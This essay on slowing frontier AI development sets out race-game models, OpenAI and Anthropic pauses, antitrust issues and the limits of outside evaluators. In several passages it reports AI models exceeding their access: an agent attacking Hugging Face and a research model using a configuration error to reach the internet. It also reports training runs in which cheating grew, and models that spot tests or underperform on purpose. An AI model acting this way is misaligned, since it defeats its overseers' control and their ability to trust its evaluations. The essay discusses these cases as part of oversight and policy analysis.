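Delaying AI by a year could mean that some patients die who might have lived. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within the next five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Grace gives the example of vaccines against strep A bacteria. US regulators banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

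Whether the price is worth paying depends on how much risk the delay removes. Suppose that AI would save 10 million lives a year and that a slowdown postponed all of this by one year. There are about 8 billion people alive, so the delay would save more lives than it cost, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than

10 million / 8 billion = 0.125%

That is one chance in 800. For someone who shares Hubinger's estimate, a year of useful safety research could easily pass this test. It would fail if the research achieved nothing or the danger didn't exist. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic and Microsoft Researchers Weigh Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Ken Archer of Microsoft puts the chance of artificial general intelligence at zero. For him, there is presumably no extinction risk to reduce, though the attack on Hugging Face shows that AI can do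 harm without general intelligence.

A slowdown wouldn't postpone every benefit of AI. Under most of the 2026 proposals, doctors and scientists could keep using existing models, and a speed limit on AI research wouldn't stop a new model from helping to design drugs. A ban on more capable models would delay more benefits, even with the medical exceptions that Yudkowsky and Soares want, because a general improvement in reasoning can help medicine too.

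*The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) argues that people who want rapid progress should favor pacing, since "smooth AI is fast AI". The argument is plausible if a serious accident would lead to panic and hasty bans. It is less persuasive as a claim that slowing down has no downside, because nobody knows whether such an accident would happen without pacing.

### Could a slowdown cause a sudden jump later?

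Some people fear that progress would build up during a pause and then arrive all at once. Grace collected a version of this objection, which holds that faster work now may make progress smoother, and that smoothness may matter more for safety than extra years.

If the number of AI chips doubles every year but a rule keeps the largest training run at its present size for two years, a company could begin a run four times as large as soon as the rule ends. Without the rule, it would probably have trained a model at twice the present size first, and safety researchers could have studied that model before the next one arrived. Ideas can accumulate too, as gw suspects they did at OpenAI before its pretraining suddenly improved.

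Regulators could reduce the danger by raising the limit in steps, with time to test the models at each step. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for larger training runs, although they would still need many to serve customers. The concern applies mainly to a hard pause with a fixed end date. A 60-day wait before using each new model for AI research would create much less of this danger, because companies would keep training and producing new models.

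Raising the limit in steps doesn't remove the stockpile, however. If the limit doubled every two years while the supply of chips doubled every year, then after two years companies would have twice as much compute as they were allowed to use, and after four years they would have four times as much. The slowdown would have given researchers more time, but the jump would also be larger if the rule collapsed or somebody broke it.

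## Can one company slow down while its rivals race?

One company can slow down alone for days or weeks, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic did. But neither stopped developing AI, and a company that held back for much longer would probably fall behind one that didn't. The Stanford panelists counted this competition among the main obstacles to a slowdown, and a simple game shows how it can keep even companies that would rather go slower from doing so.

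### Why both companies race

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The invented numbers in the table show how good each outcome is for each company, counting profit, safety and anything else it cares about.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither company is reckless, since A can sincerely want a slowdown and still do best by racing.

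The trap depends on racing alone being worth more than slowing together. Someone who thinks a careless winner could kill everyone, including itself, shouldn't value racing alone at 4. If it is worth only 2, A does best by doing whatever B does. If A thinks B will slow with probability x, slowing is worth 3x on average and racing is worth 2x + (1 − x), so A should slow if x is more than one half. The companies' problem would then be trust, and believable promises might be enough to solve it. With the numbers in the table, promises alone achieve nothing, because each company gains by breaking its promise.

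### What would make slowing the better choice?

A penalty can change the result. Let p be the chance that someone catches a company racing, and F the penalty, in the same units as the table. Racing is now worth 4 − pF if the rival slows and 1 − pF if the rival races. Slowing is worth 3 and 0 in those two cases, so it is the better choice in both when

pF > 1

To deter cheating, the penalty has to be more than twice the gain from cheating if inspectors catch half of all cheats, and more than ten times the gain if they catch one in ten. Weak inspection therefore requires very heavy penalties, but a court can't take more than a company owns.

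Companies also face each other again and again, which can hold an agreement together without an outside enforcer. Suppose each company slows as long as the other does, but races forever once the other has raced. Let w be the weight a company gives to the next round compared with the present one. Keeping the agreement brings 3 in every round. Breaking it brings 4 now and 1 in every later round. Keeping it is at least as good when

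3/(1 − w) ≥ 4 + w/(1 − w), which means w ≥ 1/3

A company would keep slowing if it cared about the next round at least a third as much as this one. That is not a demanding condition, but it assumes that B notices the cheating after one round. If B takes two rounds to notice, w, the weight the company gives the next round relative to this one, has to be at least 0.58.

Cooperation is harder when the race has an end. Nobody can retaliate after the final round, so both companies race in it. If both know which round is the last, neither has much reason to hold back in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real companies don't know when the race will end, but w, the weight a company gives the next round, has to include the chance that the present round is the last. If a company would otherwise weight the next round at 0.9 but sees a two-thirds chance that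 the present round settles everything, its w is only 0.3.

A bigger prize has a similar effect. If racing alone meant winning outright and was worth 10 instead of 4, w would have to be at least 7/9, or about 0.78. Recursive self-improvement could offer such a prize. A company that expected its AI to start improving itself within months would have the strongest reason to break an agreement at the time when slowing down mattered most.

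### A leader can slow down by the size of its lead

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race that ends when one of several teams builds the first powerful AI. Only the winner's AI counts. Each team picks a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so a team's score is its ability minus s, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI avoids disaster is the winner's s.

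A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's abilities, with the leader ahead by d. The trailing team can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. This is worth doing only if its chance of a safe victory, about s − d, is higher than s(1 − e), the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore take precautions up to

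s = d/e

without tempting the other team to overtake (or full precautions, if d/e is more than 1). With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the safety level rises to 0.5. At 0.2 or below, the leader can afford every precaution.

In the simple game, players could only slow down or race, and slowing down alone was the worst outcome. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can slow down alone as long as it doesn't use up its lead. They also found that extra teams can make the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, so can information, because a team that learns it is only slightly behind knows how little caution it needs to drop to win.

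That doesn't necessarily conflict with the repeated game, where an agreement survives only if companies can watch each other, because knowing whether a rival is keeping a promise is different from knowing how capable its AI is. OpenAI's published pretraining losses give rivals the kind of information that could be dangerous in this model, though they may also help the industry agree on a limit. The model is also stricter than reality, since its teams can't make agreements or learn from each other's work, and a team that comes second benefits only from the winner being safe.

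### How long did OpenAI pause?

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026. On August 7 it delayed its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) gives the fullest account of the summer slowdown. The pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks. Straight after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored restricted code execution fairly quickly, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. Many Astra jobs were still waiting in mid-August, and the company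 moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first.

OpenAI described the security work as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of that burden is permanent, because the company estimates that monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run. A rival that skips the monitoring can use that compute for something else.

Anthropic did not immediately follow. It argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been right about its models, but a company in a race has an interest in believing that only its rival needs to stop.

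At a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI was then so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company in that position may lose less by pausing, since it can use some of the chips the pause frees up to serve customers.

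The second training pause came later that month. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the decision came hours after a disclosure on September 25 about agents going beyond their instructions on government websites. OpenAI later explained that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on October 1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

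By those dates, the pause lasted about six days. It is sometimes reported as 11 days, but that would mean training stopped around September 20, before the disclosure, and KQED describes the disclosure as coming first.

OpenAI seems to have used the time well. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The exercise also revealed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that attackers could have exploited on many other companies' systems. Even a short pause can produce useful safety work if the staff know what they want to test.

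On September 28, OpenAI also delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The company needed to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorized behavior. The delay is fairly good evidence that safety staff can hold up a product, though OpenAI announced it the day before AI executives met President Trump, when it had plenty to gain from looking careful.

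### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic once made a firmer commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. When it explained the change, Anthropic considered what would happen if one developer paused to put safety measures in place, which is the situation worth 0 in the table.

In November, Anthropic nevertheless postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. It is moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and dozens had already moved. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic may extend it if the safety work isn't far enough along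 by then.

Moving staff to monitoring may matter more than the delay itself, because Anthropic has not paused its smaller experiments, and Amodei expects these to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Staff who now work on monitoring can't also work on making the next model more capable, although some of what they learn may help with that too.

Anthropic also limited the internal use of one frontier model while it ran more tests, and held back general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. These restrictions and the 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research are real, but Anthropic can lift all of them at any time.

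### The releases carried on

Customers would hardly have noticed a slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. On November 18, Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

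The burst of releases shows that OpenAI's pauses did not lead Google to hold its products back. Google was not necessarily training models faster, because companies finish much of the work on a model months before customers see it.

The companies were also very close. A Google model led Artificial Analysis' overall index in late October, but three weeks later the firm ranked Neon third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Racing to the Precipice* implies that a leader with so short a lead has little room for caution. But OpenAI was still near the top less than two months after its September pause. And if Lifland is roughly right that Anthropic's delay sets it back by only a few days of progress, the company could accept the delay even with a short lead.

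So far, then, companies have slowed down alone when it cost them little. Nobody has tested what happens when one gives up six months.

### What do the company leaders want?

By mid-September, the leaders of several frontier developers had backed some kind of coordinated slowdown. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collects their positions. Altman wrote that progress would still be rapid, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". OpenAI was willing to work with other developers with or without government support. Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's essay, has suggested giving competitors a week or two to examine each other's new models, since they have the knowledge and the motive to find faults.

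Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is a more cautious supporter. He wants a standards body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, probably paid for by the industry. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" but didn't want a handful of companies to control it. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, shared the aim of developing AI safely but criticized Anthropic for treating its model Claude too much like a person.

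Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown. He wrote that every developer already has "the responsibility and incentive to move at the pace required" for safety, and pointed to the "significant liability" a company faces if its models cause harm. In terms of the game, he believes pF is already greater than 1.

Liability may give a company enough reason to prevent harms that a court can trace and the company can pay for, such as a break-in at another firm, but probably not the worst harms. If an accident did $500 billion of damage, a company worth $100 billion could lose at most a fifth of that, so it would have too little reason to prevent the accident. Liability would give it no reason to prevent a disaster that left nobody alive to sue.

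Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, also relies on the market. He thinks each company should wait until it is confident in its product, and sees no need for new laws. Buyers punish products that fail them, but an agent may break into the systems of people who aren't its customers. Hugging Face, for example, hadn't bought the model that attacked it. Nvidia also sells chips to the companies in the race, so a slowdown could reduce its sales.

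Refusals like Zuckerberg's are a problem for the others because coordination gets harder with more companies. Four companies might keep an agreement among themselves but abandon it if a fifth began to catch up. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would get a "reality check" on how hard it is to pace AI at all, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on how.

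OpenAI's latest proposal doesn't solve this problem. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They argued that cautious companies would otherwise fall behind, and that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". But as Ana Maria Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say what the first limit would be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to any that didn't. Without an inspector or a penalty, pF is close to zero.

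OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also credits competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. A slowdown that left only two developers could be safer in one way but also concentrate power.

### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Amodei believes a leading company can also change its rivals' behavior by example. He says that when Anthropic publishes a safety method or adopts a responsible practice, other companies copy it because they want the same employees, customers and good press. He calls this a "race to the top" and insists that the phrase doesn't mean building safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind.

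His best example is hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates do this, other companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice.

The mechanism is believable, and embedded evaluators may be an example of it. OpenAI committed to them within four days of Anthropic. But OpenAI was under heavy pressure after the summer's incidents and might have accepted evaluators anyway.

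The race to the top would produce a slowdown only if companies gained a lot from good practice. In the table, the extra staff and goodwill would need to add more than 1 to the value of slowing, just as the expected penalty has to exceed 1. A few outside evaluators cost a frontier company very little, so a modest gain in reputation can justify using them. Giving up months of progress is a much larger sacrifice. The race to the top therefore better explains how inexpensive safety practices spread than how an industry would slow down.

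Amodei acknowledges that a company can do more to raise its rivals' standards when it is ahead, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and that the company has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but not always. His main complaint is that Anthropic leads two races at once, with rivals copying its safety practices while also trying to beat it to superintelligence. This might be a good trade if those practices were good enough, but he considers Anthropic's current standard "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes that the strategy works to some extent from second place, so Mowshowitz sees little reason for Anthropic to be first.

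He also has a small worry about the hiring story. Candidates may praise Anthropic's safety practices because they want to fit in there, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits. He still thinks the effect is usually good.

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, is more concerned with who benefits. He believes Amodei's fears are genuine but that they take "a back seat to his commercial ambitions". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he notes that Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. The leading company has much to gain from rules that preserve the current ranking. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all favor Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the government to require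 of others.

A proposal can serve a company's interests and still be a good one. Competitors could check whether a given rule burdens them more than it does Anthropic. Karpf's stronger point is that Anthropic can revise a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient. The promise it dropped in February is a clear example.

The harshest criticism came on November 18, shortly before Anthropic announced its delay. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) promoted a statement whose signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused Anthropic's executives of wearing "two faces". He wrote that they warn the public that recursive self-improvement could end in human extinction, while boasting to prospective investors that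 it is their "competitive advantage".

The institute supports this with Anthropic's own documents. In a leaked 2023 presentation, Anthropic promised investors a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching", and in the filing for its stock market listing it discloses that Claude writes more than 90% of the company's code. The institute campaigns against this kind of development, so it has picked the evidence that suits it. Even so, a company that sells shares partly on how fast its AI improves itself will find it expensive to slow that process down. A long pause would cost shareholders money, and executives would have to explain it to them.

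Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, wants Anthropic to stop the drive for self-improvement immediately and to push for a law that makes its competitors stop too. Twelve days later Amodei proposed legislation that includes speed limits, which partly meets the second request. He and the institute still disagree about the first. Amodei can argue from the game that others could continue if Anthropic stopped alone, and every other company can make the same argument about itself.

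### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

The obvious way for the companies to stop racing is to agree to slow down together, but competition law may prevent this. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Companies that jointly hold back a new product can keep charging for the old one without fear that a rival will improve on it, and a joint slowdown in AI could look exactly like that from the outside. A company that slows down on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic say they did, avoids this problem because it has made no agreement with its rivals.

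Good intentions might not protect an agreement to slow down. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous engineering. The Court rejected a defense based on competition itself being harmful. Companies that agreed to slow down because racing makes AI dangerous would be making a similar argument. A shared safety test would be easier to defend, since the companies could still compete over everything else.

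In September, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed a proposed class action that already puts this risk before a court. It accuses the developers of illegally agreeing to slow AI down, at the expense of paying customers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs would have to prove that an agreement existed, and several executives endorsing the same essay isn't obviously an agreement. The autumn's releases won't help their case either. But the suit gives company lawyers a good reason to keep executives from discussing the pace of development with each other.

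In the game, legal risk lowers the value of slowing together. If the expected cost of lawsuits were more than 2, both companies would be better off racing than keeping an agreement worth 3.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The suspicion is reasonable, because companies with a broad exemption could agree on a pace that suited them and leave smaller rivals with rules they couldn't afford to follow.

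Some people don't think the companies need an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law is clear enough to distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from a cartel, or whether the companies need clearer guidance from the authorities. Guidance would be a smaller step than an exemption. Officials could approve a particular agreement, such as a shared waiting period after each new model, and still prosecute companies that used their meetings to fix prices.

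A law could require every developer to slow down without the companies having to agree to it. It could bind even Meta, which a voluntary agreement can't do while Zuckerberg refuses to join.

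## Who would check that companies keep their commitments?

For now, outside evaluators chosen and invited by the AI companies do the checking. These evaluators can look closely and publish much of what they find, but they can't order a company to do anything, and a company can stop inviting them.

The Stanford panelists wanted more of this work. Stanford HAI lists independent testing first among their remedies, and its article argues for stronger independent evaluation right after describing Reich's worry about deception by the Hugging Face agents. That order makes sense because his worry came from reports by outsiders at METR and Redwood Research.

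The clearest evidence of what Reich wants is an open letter he and more than 100 others signed four days before HAI's article appeared. The letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is about how outside evaluation should work. Reich also knows the government's side of the problem because he worked at the US AI Safety Institute, as he mentions in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025). In Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*, a founder of the federal AI safety effort admits that its evaluators should have worked inside the frontier companies. The small team had neither the money nor the access to do this.

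Well before the summer's incidents, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) argued that outside research keeps companies from being the only judges of their own systems, and proposed legal protection for people who probe AI systems in good faith.

### What can an evaluator find out?

An evaluator who tests a finished model gives it tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and records what it does. If the model succeeds, it clearly has the ability. A string of clean results is much weaker evidence. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of cases, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is

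(1 − p)ⁿ

An evaluator who finds no bad behavior in 1,000 tests can be about 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than 0.3% of tasks, because a rate of 0.3% would produce such a result only about 5% of the time. But if a company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day, they could still behave badly in nearly 30,000 of them.

The calculation also holds only if a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and adjust their behavior. If a model recognizes 80% of the tests and behaves well in those, only 200 of the 1,000 clean results count as evidence about real use, and the limit rises to 1.5%. If it recognizes all of them, the evaluator has learned nothing about real use. A model might also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, and IAPS's *Evaluation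 Awareness* points out that the developer could then release the model with too few safeguards.

Apollo proposes white-box access, which lets testers examine a model's internals as well as its answers. Outside evaluators have often had much less. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators with limited access, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Better access also won't solve every problem. METR's staff have worked on such tests for years, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

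Inspecting training can give an earlier warning by revealing a bad incentive. Cheating became more common during one of the runs behind OpenAI's research model, and an evaluator watching that run could have asked why the training rewarded it. But training records can't show how the finished model will behave when it runs alongside a thousand copies of itself.

Companies also ask evaluators to review a safety argument, which is a company's reasoning for why its models are safe enough. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only Anthropic's report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in the reasoning but can't tell whether the facts are right. METR's review of a different section of the same report also drew on a large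 amount of private data, so METR could challenge Anthropic's view of whether the company had reached its own threshold.

After an accident, investigators can establish what happened in far more detail than any test could, as METR and Redwood did for the July attack. But they can only investigate incidents that someone has noticed and is willing to let them examine. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reporting framework provides for third-party auditors in more complex cases, but the framework is voluntary.

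### Evaluators with a desk at the company

Embedded evaluators could do all four jobs. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how they can observe models as they are trained, follow decisions about those models and speak directly to staff.

The first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and was in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. The METR team has six people and uses Anthropic's equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic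 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors in November, including Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. Musk, Hassabis and Nadella have called for embedded evaluators too, though calling for inspectors is much easier for an executive than letting them in.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep resident examiners inside the largest banks, as Syzov (2026) reports in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»*. Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the arrangement, sees it in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) as a model borrowed from nuclear safety, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants.

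Both comparisons make the AI arrangement sound stronger than it is. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors work for the government, so the bank or plant can't choose them or ask them to leave, and their agencies can order changes. The nuclear regulator can shut a reactor down. METR has no such power over Anthropic. Its one advantage over a bank examiner, whose findings about a particular bank are normally confidential, is that it can publish its conclusions, which makes an embedded evaluator more like a reporter with unusually good access than a regulator.

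### The Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organizations that evaluate AI. The people who signed its letter of September 18 include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. They want every frontier company to embed evaluators, on at least these conditions:

1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control. The company doesn't own or govern them, has no other significant business with them and never makes payment depend on what they find.
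2. **Several evaluators.** Different organizations cover different risks, and they can tell the public where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company may redact only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or customers' privacy. Evaluators can also take their concerns straight to the company's board.
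4. **Protection from retaliation.** A company can't use lawsuits to punish an unflattering conclusion, and evaluators can count on their funding even if they reach one.
5. **Access.** Evaluators see what the company's own senior risk staff see, and can talk to employees one on one.

Using several evaluators is a better safeguard than using one. A company that hires a single evaluator can look for a lenient one, but finding four lenient ones is harder, and a lenient report would stand out beside three severe ones.

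Accenture might not meet the first condition. Helping organizations use AI is a large part of its business, and if it earns significant money by bringing Anthropic's models to its clients, the signatories' test would rule it out. The evaluation fee wouldn't break the rule, provided it didn't depend on the result. Even so, Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

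Pooling has an old precedent. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses this history to argue for a new way of funding AI assessments. When many owners pay for a shared inspector, no single owner can easily get rid of one who fails his boiler. An association that also insures the boilers loses money if its inspectors are careless.

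### Does access produce useful evidence?

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how anyone can make sure that the new access leads to useful results. The question is reasonable for six people in a company that runs enormous numbers of agents. If they report that they saw nothing alarming, a reader needs to know where they looked and whether they would have recognized a problem. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, similarly says in the EconoTimes report that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

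Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have just taught the models to do well on those tests. The companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to prove or disprove.

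The usual comparison with financial audits fails because nobody yet understands frontier models well enough to be qualified to certify them. A commentary in Fortune (2026) suggests that independent verification could become a trusted signal, as audits did, and give insurers a basis for covering catastrophic AI risks. But accountants have agreed rules about what counts as revenue, and a qualified technician could have found the fault in the brewery's boiler because people already understood boilers.

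Cotra concludes that evaluators should, for now, behave more like scientists than auditors. They would investigate the big open questions and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, since they mostly learn about each other's work from what is public. Scientists who don't profit from faster AI could join the debate about standards. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones.

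I think the alignment tests alone are enough evidence that she is right about safety claims, but a promise about the pace of development is a different kind of claim.

An evaluator can check whether Anthropic waited 14 days before using a new model in its research, even if the evaluator doesn't know whether the model is safe.

### Are the evaluators independent?

Bak-Coleman objects that the evaluators are tied to AI companies through money and careers. He mapped the links between AI companies, billionaires, charities and the forum's member organizations. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and careers to do the most good and has funded much AI safety research. He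 asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for the inspectors.

He also applies METR's test to the field. METR asks its staff to list every potential conflict of interest and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would trust the assessment materially less. The test is demanding because evaluators can fail it without having done anything wrong.

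Some of the ties are close. Curi reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended, and that METR takes no money from frontier companies. People in the field add that their field has always been small, and that someone who has worked at a frontier company is well placed to judge its models.

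The forum has a written standard, AEF-1, which METR and other evaluators have begun to use. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found several gaps in it. The standard's checklist covers whether an evaluator works for the company during the evaluation, but not whether she recently worked there or hopes to soon. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, and the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.

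Bak-Coleman found that example in METR's own disclosures, which weakens it somewhat, because readers could see the conflict and discount the findings accordingly. But disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it, and METR could have kept that person off the assessment.

AEF-1 also doesn't expressly bar a company from controlling its rival's evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. Bak-Coleman says that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

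The hardest problem to fix is probably that evaluators depend on companies for future access. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, and no private standard can do much about this while companies choose their evaluators.

Shortly before Anthropic sold shares, METR told the public that the company might have crossed a safety threshold, which is some evidence against the charge of capture. Critics also disagree about how the evaluators are biased. Some White House officials and AI executives think they are too close to the leading companies, while others distrust their links to effective altruism, whose members tend to worry more than most people about AI catastrophe. Using evaluators with different backers and prior views would help with both suspicions.

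### Who decides what the public sees?

*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The company keeps some control over what its evaluators publish, which is a good reason for doubt.

Anthropic's control over what outside reviewers publish has weakened. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues was agreed under older terms, which let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything, although it made no redactions. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Under the terms Anthropic announced in October, it has no veto and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of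 model architecture. METR may also say whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR's right to comment is useful but has limits. In November, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information. Cotra wants readers to be able to check the conclusion for themselves, and they still can't.

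Companies have legitimate reason to be cautious about giving evaluators deep access, because attackers could steal secrets from any evaluator that has it. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

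### The dismissals at OpenAI

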